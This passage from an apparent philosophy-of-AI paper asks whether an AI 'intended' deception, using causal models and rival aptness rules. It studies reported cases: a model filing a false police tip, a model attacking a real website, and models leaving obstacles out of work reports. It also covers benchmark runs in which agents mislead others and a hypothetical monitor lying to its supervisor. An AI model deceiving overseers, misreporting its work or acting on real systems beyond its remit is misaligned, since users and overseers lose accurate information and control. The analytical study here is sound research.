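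Better evidence about a model's beliefs would make many labels more reliable. But to label an evasive answer that leaves someone undecided, labellers would still need to agree on whether aiming to cause indecision counts as deception.

### A false tip to the police

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. If nobody believed it, nobody was deceived, but Claude might still have intended someone to believe it.

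Two models can explain the act. In both, F is 1 if Claude completes the form, and B is 1 if someone at the police believes the tip. The reference policy is to stop without submitting anything.

In the form model, Claude's payoff is 1 if F is 1, perhaps because its task was to get through a series of web pages. Stopping would have been just as good if the form were certain to be complete anyway, so Claude intended to complete the form. Making it certain that the police would believe a false tip would have made no difference, so Claude did not intend them to believe it. In the belief model, the payoff is 1 if B is 1, perhaps because Claude was trying to get a response from the police. Stopping would then have been just as good if the police were certain to believe the tip anyway, so Claude did intend them to believe it.

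A third possibility is that Claude thought the site was not real, as has happened in other tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes Anthropic's explanation that, in several incidents where Claude attacked real systems, it had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it. In one of these incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. If Haiku 4.5 similarly thought the site was not real, it did not think any real police officers were involved, so it could not have intended them to believe anything.

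It would help to know what Claude's instructions were, what they implied about the site, and what Claude wrote in its reasoning before it submitted the tip. Anthropic could also run the task again on a copy of the site that accepts any text. If Claude then labelled its entry as a test, that would favour the form model. If it still invented information that a detective might believe, that would favour the belief model. So far the disagreement can be explained by missing facts, and nothing suggests that two well-informed modellers would have to disagree.

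### Reports that leave out obstacles

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November 2026 describes a less dramatic failure. In two tests, the new models were more likely than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to omit from their reports an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

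For example, a user might ask an AI to analyse several files, one of which is missing. The AI analyses the others and reports the results without mentioning the gap, and the user accepts the work. In the habit model, the payoff depends only on the form of the report, perhaps because training favoured short reports that concentrate on results. The user's belief doesn't affect the payoff, so the AI did not intend that belief. In the acceptance model, the payoff depends on whether the user accepts the work, which depends on whether she believes that something was missing. If the variable for her belief can take three values, this model implies that the AI intended her to believe falsely that the analysis was complete.

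The success of the extra instructions doesn't show which causal model is right. The instructions may have informed the AI that a good report mentions obstacles, which fits the habit model. They may also have given it a stronger incentive to avoid omissions, which fits the acceptance model. As with the sentence about C-4, one change to the prompt can alter both what an AI knows and what it pursues.

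A better test would compare how often the AI leaves out obstacles that would lead a user to reject the work with how often it leaves out harmless ones, such as a file that turned out to be a duplicate. The habit model predicts equal rates, while the acceptance model predicts that the AI will leave out the damaging obstacles more often. If OpenAI ran this test and found equal rates, that would be evidence against the acceptance model.

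Suppose instead that the damaging obstacles were missing far more often and that other tests also supported the acceptance model. We would then know a good deal about what the AI was doing, but some underdetermination could still arise in two ways.

One is the problem from Case A. Before she reads the report, the user may never have thought about missing files. The omission might lead her to believe that every file was there, or she might go on not thinking about it, and she accepts the work either way. A modeller who gives these two states separate values can conclude that the AI intended a false belief, while one who combines them can conclude only that it intended her not to learn about the gap. A false belief is a natural description of an AI's aim when it states a falsehood, as in Case A, but the weaker description is at least as natural when it stays silent. We should therefore most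 expect to meet this disagreement in practice when an AI omits something.

The other concerns whether the omission caused the user's false belief, if she formed one. To show that it did, we have to consider a report that mentions the missing file, and some normality orderings don't allow this. If we rank reports by what they should contain, a report that mentions the file is more normal than the actual one, and the omission is a cause. If we rank them by what this AI's reports usually contain, the omission is a cause if the AI only occasionally leaves obstacles out, but not if it nearly always does.

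## Is there a fact about intent that settles the matter?

Suppose OpenAI tested the omitted obstacles thoroughly and every result supported the acceptance model, but two modellers still disagreed about whether the AI intended a false belief. Is one of them mistaken? The most developed answers come from the philosophy of causation, where philosophers have long dealt with verdicts that vary with the model. Only some of these answers also apply to intention.

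### What the modeller contributes

Halpern and Pearl define causation relative to a model and don't try to turn the result into an absolute verdict. According to Halpern and Hitchcock, the subjective part is the modeller's choice of variables, and the world then fixes the equations. In Case A, it is a fact about the world that the service keeps running unless the supervisor believes it is faulty, but the modeller chooses whether indecision should have its own value.

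This division fits the way such disputes go. An engineer can refute an equation with an experiment, as in the example of the automatic approval, but no one can refute a variable's range that way. A critic can only object that the range combines things worth distinguishing or makes a distinction that isn't worth making.

Fischer (2021), in *Actual Causation*, makes a similar division when discussing people who agree about the causal structure of a situation but not about what caused what. If their models mark some states as defaults and others as deviations, they can find out whether they disagree about the structure, which is a matter of evidence, or about which possibilities are relevant, which is a matter of norms. Case C is a disagreement about norms. Fischer also separates several concepts of causation. An event is a total cause of an effect if the effect would not have happened without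 it. Both modellers in Case C must agree that the AI's message was not a total cause, since the manual would have convinced the technician anyway. They disagree only about a weaker kind of causation. Fischer thinks some causal claims are used to show who was responsible, so it would not be surprising if norms affected them.

The obvious objection is that an intention belongs to the agent. The monitoring AI had whatever aim it had before anyone built a causal model, and its developer can't change that aim by redefining a variable.

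A subjectivist can agree. A surveyor who records heights to the nearest metre doesn't change the hill, and the modeller likewise changes only what we can say about the AI. But on this view, "the AI intended a false belief" is like "the ground is level", which is incomplete until we know the resolution. The view also doesn't prevent a developer from choosing the resolution at which its product looks best.

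### Relative to what could have happened

In *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, McDonald accepts that causal verdicts are relative but denies that this makes them subjective. She distinguishes two properties that people often conflate. Causation is real if the answers to causal questions don't depend on our minds or language, and it is objective, in her sense, if those questions have a single determinate answer. She holds that causation is real but not objective.

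Her argument begins with the train that can reach a station by either of two tracks, an example she works through in her dissertation, also called *Actual Causation* (McDonald 2022). The states of the two tracks are independent only if there could have been a second train. If there could have been only one, "the left track is occupied" and "the right track is occupied" must be two values of a single variable. If there could have been two, we need two variables, because that single variable would have no value for the case where both tracks are occupied. Each model is accurate on one supposition and inaccurate on the other, although the actual train and tracks are the same in both cases.

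McDonald concludes that a model is accurate only relative to a modal profile, a specification of the ways things could have gone. The accuracy of a model's equations also depends on this profile. Alice is a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things, and she lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. She pecks at a scarlet chip. If X is 1 when the chip is red and Y is 1 when she pecks, the equation Y = X implies that she would peck if the chip were red. That is true if the chip could only have been scarlet or cyan, and false if it could have been crimson. McDonald finds that our intuitions about whether the chip's being red caused her to peck are fuzzy until someone says which colours were possible, and then they become clear.

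She therefore treats causation as a relation between a cause, an effect and a modal profile. She compares this to simultaneity. In special relativity, two events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference, but physicists don't decide when things happen. Similarly, once we have fixed the modal profile, what caused what isn't up to us.

McDonald has two replies to the suggestion that a universal model, one that includes every possibility, could restore absolute verdicts. The first uses an example from Daniel Hausman, Reuben Stern and Naftali Weinberger, in which a cylinder of gas has a piston on top. If the piston moves freely, the weight on it determines the pressure, and the pressure and temperature determine the volume. If someone locks the piston, its position determines the volume, and the volume and temperature determine the pressure. Locking the piston thus reverses the arrow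 between pressure and volume. An intervention in a causal model can cut a variable off from its causes, but it can't reverse other arrows, so no single model covers both arrangements.

She also replies that a universal model would contain far too many causes. Under the laws of physics, a car parked near Seattle in 1932 could have passed through a wormhole to Wuhan in 2019 and killed the first COVID-19 patient before the virus spread. If we count every such possibility, parking the car was a direct cause of the pandemic.

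This view handles the dispute about deception in Case C well. McDonald doesn't build norms into causation, but she lets them influence which modal profile people have in mind. The modeller who counts the AI's message as a cause can be right relative to a profile in which the manual could have been accurate, and the other modeller can be right relative to a profile in which it couldn't.

Case A is harder because the modellers share a profile and differ only in how they divide its possibilities. On McDonald's definition, one thing causes another, relative to a profile, if at least one apt model with that profile implies that it does. If we treat intention the same way, the AI intended a false belief, because the three-value model is apt. But the model that separates "fairly sure" from "nearly sure" is also apt, so we again get the implausible result that the AI intended the supervisor to be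 nearly sure.

To avoid this, a relativist could make intention relative to a range as well as a profile. Each verdict would then be true relative to its range, regardless of what anyone thought of it. But the comparison with simultaneity would be weaker, because a frame of reference corresponds to a physical state of motion, while a range may correspond only to someone's interest in a distinction.

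Another objection is practical, because a court or regulator that asks whether an AI deceived someone doesn't want to be asked "relative to what?" McDonald thinks this is usually clear from context. Suppose the Prince of Wales promises to water a plant but eats biscuits instead, and the plant wilts. If the greenhouse is unlocked only while the biscuits are out, at the far end of the palace, he can't do both. Relative to those arrangements, eating the biscuits caused the plant to wilt. She suggests that people resist saying so because they prefer causal claims that hold in many everyday settings and don't require them to keep track of unusual arrangements. This explains why we favour some profiles over others without making causation depend on us. But it explains preferences about everyday events, and investigators of an unfamiliar system may not have settled preferences yet.

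### Would a better theory of causation remove the relativity?

Gallow blames the existing definitions of causation, whose verdicts change when we remove variables that don't matter. He published his alternative in 2021 as *A Model-Invariant Theory of Causation*. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Holger Andreas and Mario Günther call it the strongest competitor to their own theory.

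In an earlier draft, *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, Gallow (2018) requires any two correct models that both contain the variables C and E to agree about whether C's value caused E's. Gallow then gives rules for removing variables from a correct model without making it incorrect. For example, suppose a match lights if someone strikes it and there is oxygen. If there is oxygen, we can delete that variable and write that the match lights if someone strikes it. If there is no oxygen, we can't delete the variable, because the match would stay unlit whatever happens, and Gallow requires every equation to be able to produce every value of its variable. We can also delete a variable in the middle of a chain, such as the current between a switch and a lamp, if it has one direct cause and at most one direct effect, and no arrow runs directly from that cause to that effect.

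These modest rules cause trouble for the Halpern-Pearl definition. Return to the story in which Suzy throws while Billy stands ready to throw if she doesn't. Let P be 1 if Billy is prepared to throw, and let SH be 1 if Suzy's rock hits:

> BT = P and not ST  
> SH = ST  
> BS = SH or BT.

Suzy's throw is a cause of the shattering, because if we hold Billy's throw at its actual value of 0, the bottle breaks only if she throws. But P is 1, so we may delete it, leaving BT = not ST. Billy's throw is now a mere link between Suzy's throw and the bottle, so we may delete that too:

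> SH = ST  
> BS = SH or not ST.

The model no longer has a variable for Billy, so we can't hold his throw fixed. If Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle breaks whatever value we give SH. Her throw is therefore no longer a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition.

Gallow checks dependence one step at a time instead. We test whether the shattering depended on the hit by looking only at the equation for BS and keeping its other direct causes at their actual values. On this test, the bottle would have survived without the hit in both models. The hit depended on the throw, so the throw was a cause in both models.

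Not every chain of this kind is enough for causation. Suppose a dog bites Michael's right hand, so he hails a taxi with his left, and the taxi stops. The stopping depends on his hailing with his left hand, which depends on the bite, but the bite didn't make the taxi stop. Gallow says this is because the contrasts don't match. The taxi stopped because Michael hailed it with his left hand rather than not at all, while the bite explains only why he used his left hand rather than his right. The full theory adds other conditions, some of which depend on which values of a variable are its defaults.

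This theory appears at first to settle Case A. In the three-value model, the supervisor becomes convinced if the report is "sound" and suspicious if it is "faulty". No report leaves her undecided, so the equation for her belief can't produce one of its values. By Gallow's standard, that makes the model incorrect, which leaves only the two-value model.

But the modeller who prefers three values can easily repair this by adding a variable L, which is 1 if the supervisor reads the report. If she doesn't read it, she remains undecided. All three values are now possible, so the equation passes, and by the intention test the AI still intended her to believe that the service was sound. The two-value model is also still correct, with or without L. Gallow's requirement that correct models agree applies only to variables that both models contain. It guarantees that the modellers agree about whether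 the report kept the service running, which they never disputed. It can't be used to compare their claims about her belief, because a variable with three values and a variable with two are different variables. The rules for simplifying models don't help, since they delete whole variables and never merge two values of one. Matching contrasts doesn't help either, since it starts from the values that the modeller has supplied.

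Gallow's theory is about causation, and the intention test was already stable when we added variables by conservative extension. The theory might help more with Case C, where the dispute is about causation and the modellers use the same variables but different defaults. If those defaults led to different verdicts, Gallow's requirement would imply that at least one model was incorrect, but not which one. Gallow accepts that any theory of this kind needs an independent account of defaults to be complete, and notes that defaults may depend on what else we take for granted. For instance, if we already know that your food is poisoned, your death may count as the default.

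McDonald thinks anyone who regards causation as independent of us should resist putting any norms into it. Gallow can answer that equations alone don't distinguish the king's antidote from a rock that breaks a window, so we have to add something to them. Gallow still defends the distinction between defaults and deviations in later work.

### The agent's own model

The intention test uses the agent's causal model, not the observer's, which is why Louis, who ran over his uncle without recognising him, didn't intend to kill him that way. This suggests that we could settle the disagreement by finding out which model the AI itself uses and taking the variables from it.

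A theorem in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) helps here. An agent that performs nearly as well as possible under a large range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The closer the agent comes to perfect performance, the closer its model comes to the true one.

A small example illustrates the proof. An agent gets a reward of 1 if it correctly forecasts whether it will rain. We tell it that a machine will make it rain with probability *q* and otherwise leave the weather alone. If *p* is the natural chance of rain, the total chance is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*, and the agent should forecast rain once this exceeds one half. Suppose we raise *q* gradually and the agent switches to "rain" at *q* = 3/8. Then 3/8 + (5/8)*p* = 1/2, so we can infer from the agent's choices alone that *p* = 0.2. Next, we force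 a barometer to read low. If the switching point moves, the agent treats the barometer as a cause of rain; if it stays at 3/8, the agent does not. An agent that got this wrong would make worse forecasts after we tampered with the barometer. By combining enough such changes, we can recover the arrows and probabilities for everything that affects the agent's reward.

The theorem applies only when the agent's decision doesn't influence the other variables on which its payoff depends. This is true of a weather forecast, which doesn't affect the rain, but not of a deceptive report, which works by affecting someone's belief. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. If such an agent reliably achieves a wide enough variety of multi-step goals, its choices reveal how likely it thinks each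 action is to lead from one state to another.

However, both theorems depend on a prior choice of variables. The 2024 proof starts with a list of variables and defines changes to the environment as interventions on them. The 2025 proof starts with a list of states. Someone who lists two belief states will recover a model with two, while someone who lists three can recover a model with three by testing the agent on changes that separate them.

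Still, such tests could tell us something about Case A. Suppose the monitoring AI can also give an evasive reply, and we introduce an auditor who demonstrates the fault to any supervisor convinced that the service is sound but leaves undecided supervisors alone. Reassurance now leads to a shutdown, and evasion doesn't. If the AI promptly switches to evasion, it must in some way distinguish convinced supervisors from undecided ones. If it keeps reassuring supervisors despite the shutdowns, that is some evidence that it doesn't make this distinction, and the three-value model would then be a poor candidate for the AI's own model.

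So the agent's own model can rule out ranges finer than the agent can distinguish, but it can't show that a range is too fine for the agent's aim. A person who can tell scarlet from crimson may still want only to wear something red. Similarly, an AI that adapts to the auditor can distinguish the two states, but it had no reason to prefer one to the other before the auditor arrived. A very capable AI would presumably also adapt to an auditor who visited only supervisors who were nearly sure. If we assumed that its aims included every distinction in its model, we would again have to say that it intended the supervisor to be nearly sure.

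A defender of this approach could look for the aim inside the network instead of inferring it from behaviour. If the AI wrote a plan that included "convince her that it is sound", and the plan controlled its search for an action, that would favour the three-value model even though both models predict the same choices. This is the best reason to expect that some disputes of this form have an answer. Others may not, because many incompatible algorithms can fit one network, and an aim may take the form of a score that is high whenever the service keeps running, with no part that represents the supervisor being convinced.

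### Rival translations or rival hypotheses?

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what makes it true that a person means or believes one thing and not another. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist studying a language unrelated to any known one. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts, so "gavagai" could mean either, and pointing can't separate them. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but would first have to translate the speaker's word for "same", and could adjust that translation to fit either meaning of "gavagai". Quine concludes that two translators could write manuals that both fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and yet conflict with each other.

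Quine thinks no hidden fact makes one translation manual the correct one. In a 1970 article, *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation*, he contrasts this with physics, where several theories might fit all possible observations. He argues that the choice of translation would remain open even if we had settled every truth of physics. This matches the definition of residual underdetermination, except that the definition refers to "every relevant fact" instead of "every truth of physics".

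Donald Davidson's *Radical Interpretation* (1973) tries to narrow the choice with a principle of charity, under which we interpret speakers so that what they hold true is, as far as possible, true. If Kurt says "Es regnet" when it is raining near him, and other German speakers do the same, we have some evidence that the sentence is true when it is raining near the speaker. This principle won't decide Case A, because the AI is not mistaken about anything in either model.

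Davidson doesn't mind if some choice remains. In *Belief and the Basis of Meaning* (1974), he compares it to the choice of a scale. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 correctly represent how much someone values three options, then so do −17, −2 and 13, because the gaps are still equal. Anyone can convert one scale into the other, and nothing of interest changes. The modellers in Case A also agree about what would happen under any intervention, but converting the three-value model into the two-value one changes the answer to the question at issue, whether the AI intended a false belief, from yes to no. Davidson could reply that this distinction then has no significance for this particular AI. That is easier to accept in Case A, where the AI stated a falsehood on either account, than in the case where it left a missing file out of a report, because there the alternative to intending a false belief is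 merely keeping quiet.

David Lewis resists Quine's conclusion. In his article, also called *Radical Interpretation* (1974), he asks how all the physical facts about a man named Karl could determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis lists constraints on a solution, including a version of charity and a requirement that Karl's beliefs and desires make sense of his behaviour. He allows that perhaps no solution satisfies all of them perfectly, and that different compromises may then be equally good. But if someone proved that two quite different solutions satisfied every constraint perfectly, Lewis would conclude that we had not yet found all the constraints.

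On Lewis's view, Cases A and B would show only that the list of aptness conditions is unfinished. Lewis presents this as a credo, and Quine could reply that adopting a new constraint to break a tie is a decision rather than a discovery. But Lewis thinks the constraints come from our ordinary understanding of persons, so we may already be relying on one that nobody has written down. If people who knew all the facts of Case A nearly always gave the same verdict, and did so in new cases of the same form, that would suggest an unstated constraint. If they disagreed, or changed their answers when the wording changed, Quine's interpretation would look better. Even a stable verdict might reflect how people think about other people, though, so applying it to an AI would take a further argument.

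Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a reason for calling intentions real without expecting a unique answer. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it lets someone describe the data more briefly than listing every item would. Beliefs and desires are patterns in behaviour, and we find them because they let us predict what people do with very little effort. Two observers may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each accepting some errors in exchange for simplicity. Dennett thinks that both patterns can be real, and that there need not be a deeper fact about which one captures the person's true beliefs.

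Under this standard, the better model of Case A depends on what we want to predict. The two-value model is shorter and predicts the AI's reports as well as the three-value model does. But we need the third value if we also want to predict the supervisor, because she will certify the service only if she is convinced. That is a reason to include three possible states of mind for her in the model, but not yet a reason to make the difference between them part of the AI's aims.

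Rival verdicts about intention are like rival hypotheses as long as something in the AI could favour one of them, such as a written plan, a lower payoff that it would accept, or a mechanism that responds to a person's conviction and not merely to the absence of suspicion. Where nothing of that kind exists, the verdicts are more like Quine's rival translation manuals, but the indeterminacy is much narrower. Quine's manuals may differ about almost every sentence, whereas the two modellers agree that the AI said something false, that it did so to keep the service running, and that it intended the supervisor not to believe the truth. They can't settle whether it also intended her to believe the opposite.

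## When can a safety evaluation tolerate disagreement between apt models?

The company that runs the monitoring AI in Case A has to decide what to do about it, even if its two modellers never agree on whether the AI intended to cause a false belief. The company could adopt a rule that turns several verdicts into one. It could also check whether its decision depends on the verdict.

### Turning many verdicts into one

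Philosophers who define causation with causal models already need a rule of this kind. McDonald divides such a definition into three parts: a recipe for reading causes off a model, an account of which models are apt, and a quantifier, which sets how many apt models must satisfy the recipe. Most such philosophers choose "at least one", so one event caused another if any apt model implies it did, but Ned Hall chooses "all". McDonald points out in her work on relativism that without a quantifier, the recipe determines only whether one event caused another relative to a particular model.

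McDonald thinks the choice between "at least one" apt model and "all" apt models matters less than it seems, because each needs different aptness conditions. "At least one" works if the conditions exclude every model that contains a spurious cause, and "all" works if they exclude every model that lacks a real one. Halpern and Pearl defend their choice of model instead of counting models, which McDonald interprets as using "all" with conditions so strict that only one model, or one group of equivalent models, passes.

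But we can tighten the conditions this way only if we know which verdicts are mistaken, and in Case A we don't. Both models pass every condition, and the AI intended a false belief under "at least one" but not under "all".

Both rules also become more extreme as evaluators consider more models. Under "at least one", an extra model can only add to the intentions attributed to the AI, which is how we reached the implausible result that it intended the supervisor to be nearly sure. Under "all", an extra model can only remove intentions, so a developer who wants to avoid a finding that the AI intended to deceive needs just one apt model that treats being misled and being undecided as the same state.

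Supervaluation is a compromise that philosophers developed partly to deal with vague words. Wherever we draw the line between bald and not bald, a man with no hair is bald and a man with a full head of hair is not. Whether a man with thinning hair is bald depends on where we draw the line, so it is indeterminate. If we treat each apt model as one way of drawing the line, an act is deceptive if it is deceptive in every apt model, not deceptive if it is deceptive in none, and otherwise indeterminate.

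| Rule | Deception in every apt model | Deception in some | Deception in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | Deceptive | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
| All | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Supervaluation | Deceptive | Indeterminate | Not deceptive |

Supervaluation separates disputed cases from clear ones. It can also settle a statement whose parts remain unsettled. In both models of Case A, the AI intended either to convince the supervisor or merely to keep her from believing in a fault, but which of the two it intended differs between the models.

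However, people can also disagree about whether a case is indeterminate, because the result depends on which models we admit, and philosophers dispute some of the aptness conditions. In Case C, someone who accepts both normality orderings will find it indeterminate whether the AI's message caused the technician's belief, while someone who rejects normality orderings altogether will say that it did.

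An evaluator can report each verdict with the model that produced it, instead of combining the verdicts. The evaluator might write, for example, "With three possible states of belief, and honesty as the reference policy, the AI intended a false belief." That statement remains true whatever other models imply. But readers can compare two such reports only if both evaluators used the same kind of model, and a reader who has to act must still choose which verdict to use.

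### Checking whole models, not separate conditions

On the traditional definition, an AI deceives someone only if it both intended and caused a false belief. An evaluator can be wrong to conclude that the AI deceived someone just because at least one apt model contains the intention and at least one contains the causation.

Suppose we add two details to Case C, in which an AI and a manual both falsely tell a technician that a second copy of a backup exists. First, the site's rules require the AI to refer every question about backups to an administrator, although it almost never does. Second, the technician will delete the backup unless she believes it is the only copy. The AI therefore expects that a referral would leave her unsure whether a second copy exists, and that she would delete the backup anyway. As before, the AI doesn't know what the manual contains.

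One modeller compares everything with what usually happens. This AI usually tells the truth, so the reference policy is honesty, and relative to that policy the AI intended the false belief. But manuals at this site are usually wrong, so by the same standard the AI's message was not a cause of the belief.

The other modeller compares everything with what the rules require, and they required the AI to refer the technician to an administrator. A referral would have served the AI's purpose equally well, so relative to that policy the AI intended nothing. But manuals ought to be accurate, so the AI's message was a cause.

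| Standard of comparison | Did the AI intend the false belief? | Did its message cause the belief? | Did it deceive her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What usually happens | Yes | No | No |
| What the rules require | No | Yes | No |
| "At least one", applied to each column | Yes | Yes | No |

Neither model contains deception, but an evaluator who checks the conditions separately will find both conditions met. A modeller might be allowed to combine the standards in one model, comparing the AI with its usual honesty and the manual with what it ought to contain. The combined model does contain deception, and if it is apt, "at least one" implies that the AI deceived her. But the evaluator then has to defend the combined model as a whole.

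The "all" rule avoids this problem, because if every model contains the intention and every model contains the causation, then every model contains both. Under supervaluation, it is indeterminate here whether the AI intended the belief and indeterminate whether the AI caused it, but the AI determinately did not deceive her, since neither model contains deception. An evaluator who combined the two indeterminate answers could wrongly conclude that it is also indeterminate whether the AI deceived her.

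Legal theorists call a similar puzzle the doctrinal paradox. Suppose a defendant is liable only if a contract was valid and he broke it. One judge thinks both are true, another thinks the contract was valid but he didn't break it, and a third thinks he broke its terms but it wasn't valid. A majority accepts each condition, but only one of the three judges would hold him liable.

### Does the decision depend on the verdict?

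An invented example shows how to check. Suppose that missing a real case of deception costs a company 100, and that intervening when there was none costs 10. Let *p* be the probability that the AI intended to deceive. Doing nothing has an expected cost of 100*p*, and intervening has an expected cost of 10(1 − *p*). Intervening is therefore cheaper if

> *p* > 10 / (100 + 10),

which is about 9 per cent. If a false alarm costs 50 instead of 10, the threshold rises to 50/150, or one third.

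Now suppose that, given the same evidence, the apt models yield values of *p* from 20 to 70 per cent. The table gives the expected costs at the two ends of this range.

| Probability of intent | Do nothing | Intervene, if a false alarm costs 10 | Intervene, if a false alarm costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 8 | 40 |
| 70% | 70 | 3 | 15 |

If the loss from a false alarm is 10, the company should intervene whichever model it uses, so the modellers don't need to agree. If the loss is 50, the company should do nothing if its model gives a probability of 20 per cent, and intervene if it gives 70 per cent. More generally, the company should intervene under every model when the loss is below 25 and do nothing under every model when it is above about 233, so the disagreement affects the decision only between those figures.

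Averaging the models' figures makes sense if the models are rival hypotheses. In the automatic approval example, either A = B or A = M was correct, and an investigator could reasonably give each a probability. But under residual underdetermination, no further fact makes one model correct. If the company intervened because the midpoint is 45 per cent, its weight of one half for each model would not be the probability of anything. The weight would only express how much the company cares about one way of dividing the possibilities compared with another.

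The company could avoid weighting the models by choosing the action with the lower worst-case expected loss. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 50, the expected loss is at most 40 for intervening and at most 70 for doing nothing, so the company would intervene. This rule is a form of precaution, and the company would have to defend it as a principle in its own right.

More testing can bring the estimates together only if the models differ about a fact that someone could check. Before paying for another round of tests, the company should ask its modellers what result would change their minds.

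### Does the ranking depend on the rule?

Many evaluations compare systems instead of judging a single act. In another invented example, evaluators collect 200 transcripts from each of two AI systems and count the deceptive ones.

| Rule for each transcript | System one | System two |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive in all apt models | 30 (15%) | 40 (20%) |
| Deceptive in at least one | 80 (40%) | 50 (25%) |

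System two looks worse than system one under "all" but better under "at least one". A regulator that allowed any rate up to 30 per cent could still approve system two, though not system one, without choosing between the rules.

These totals don't show how each model ranks the two systems. Suppose there are only two apt models, and they disagree about 50 of system one's transcripts and 10 of system two's. If each model classifies half of each system's disputed transcripts as deceptive, each model's total is 55 deceptive transcripts for system one and 45 for system two, so both rank system one as more deceptive. The "all" rule reverses this shared ranking.

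Suppose instead that one model counts every disputed transcript as deceptive and the other counts none. The first model then gives 80 and 50, the second gives 30 and 40, and they disagree about the ranking. The combined totals are the same in both situations, so evaluators should publish the rate under each model.

Something similar happens with real data. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) had groups of four AI agents play a game in which each agent chooses one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it. Any agent that enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. Only one agent knows which room that is, and nobody tells it to mislead the others.

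Casey and colleagues count this agent's behaviour as deceptive if it neither shares the information nor uses it to help the others. By this definition, the eight models they tested behaved deceptively in 73 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 6 per cent of its runs, while Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in all of theirs.

The three models at 100 per cent behaved differently. Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90 per cent of its runs, and Fable 5 in 82 per cent. Grok 4.6 stayed silent, or endorsed a plan that put another agent in the death room, in 69 per cent. If silence and endorsement are excluded, Grok's rate falls to 31 per cent, while Opus's stays at 90 or above and Fable's at 82 or above. Readers can calculate these rates because Casey and colleagues report each kind of behaviour separately, so that others can apply a narrower definition.

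### How evaluations in 2025 and 2026 treat intent

*Four Bridges* drops intent from its definition of deception. Casey and colleagues note that this definition, unlike the one in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, also covers merely leaving someone uninformed.

Casey and colleagues do, however, make a choice that resembles the one between an agent's own model and a model of what actually happened. The game sometimes cuts off a message or fails to deliver it, so they classify each run twice, once by what the informed agent wrote and once by what the other agents received. The two classifications differ in only 13 of 392 runs in this game. Evaluators could similarly classify each run under two ranges for a belief variable and report how often the verdict changed.

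Parts of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also report how often models mislead users, without testing for intent. One evaluation measures how often a model's final report on a coding task misrepresents something, such as whether the model completed an action or verified its work. Another gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, disables the search tool, and counts the reports that don't mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its coding work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra and failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often. These comparisons don't require anyone to decide what either model wanted the user to believe.

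When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described an automated assessment that combined deception with other misaligned behaviour, such as helping a user misuse the model. The overall level of this behaviour was low for Mythos 5 and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. A reader can't tell from an overall level whether two models deceive equally often, let alone whether a different definition of intent would change the comparison.

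Another approach is to test whether an AI says what it believes to be false, which is easier to detect than an intention to mislead. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes this as useful but finds that it has many of the same problems. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the instructions cast the AI as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House. After a possible breach, the President asks whether the documents are secure. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that they were, but it wrote the reply like a scene in a novel, describing its own posture and gaze.

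MASK would mark this reply as dishonest. But if Gemini took the prompt as an invitation to write fiction, its own model contained no real President who could form a false belief. Testing only for known falsehoods doesn't remove this difficulty, because a line of dialogue may not count as a false statement. Such a test also misses deception without false statements, as when a report doesn't mention that a file is missing.

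### Leaving intent to the graders

Other evaluations rely on a person or an AI to judge whether a response was deceptive. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software development, uses an AI judge that is given the user's request, the system's recorded thoughts and answer, and a set of criteria. The benchmark reports hallucinations and failures of ability separately from deception, so the judge has to distinguish an honest mistake from an attempt to mislead. The judge is Kimi K2.6, chosen because its judgments agreed most closely with people's.

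*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI monitor the question, the system's reasoning, its answer and the correct response. The monitor flags a response that carries out an attempt to mislead or materially helps one. It doesn't flag ordinary errors or deceptive plans that the system considered and rejected. If the evidence is insufficient, it labels the response not deceptive.

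Like the "all" rule, that default counts doubtful cases as negative. This makes false accusations less likely, but the resulting rate doesn't distinguish clearly honest responses from those that nobody could classify.

Asad and colleagues also asked the systems how likely each answer was to be true and, separately, how firmly they could defend it. The systems often reported that they could defend a deceptive answer more firmly than they believed it. A low reported belief helped identify deceptive answers even when nobody had asked for a false one. These reports bear on whether the system believed what it said, although Asad and colleagues caution that they don't directly reveal an internal belief. They don't show whether the system intended anyone else to believe the answer.

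Graders can agree closely, and researchers often measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two graders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. If they would agree by chance on half the transcripts and actually agree on 90 per cent, kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.8.

*Lies We Can See* (2026) studies AI agents that act as impostors in a social game. Annotators had to infer the impostor's intent from raw logs. *DECOR* (2026) reports a check on DeceptionBench, a benchmark originally labelled by an AI judge. Two experts labelled 600 of its scenarios by hand, looking for invented facts, concealed risks and vague framing. The table gives the figures from these studies.

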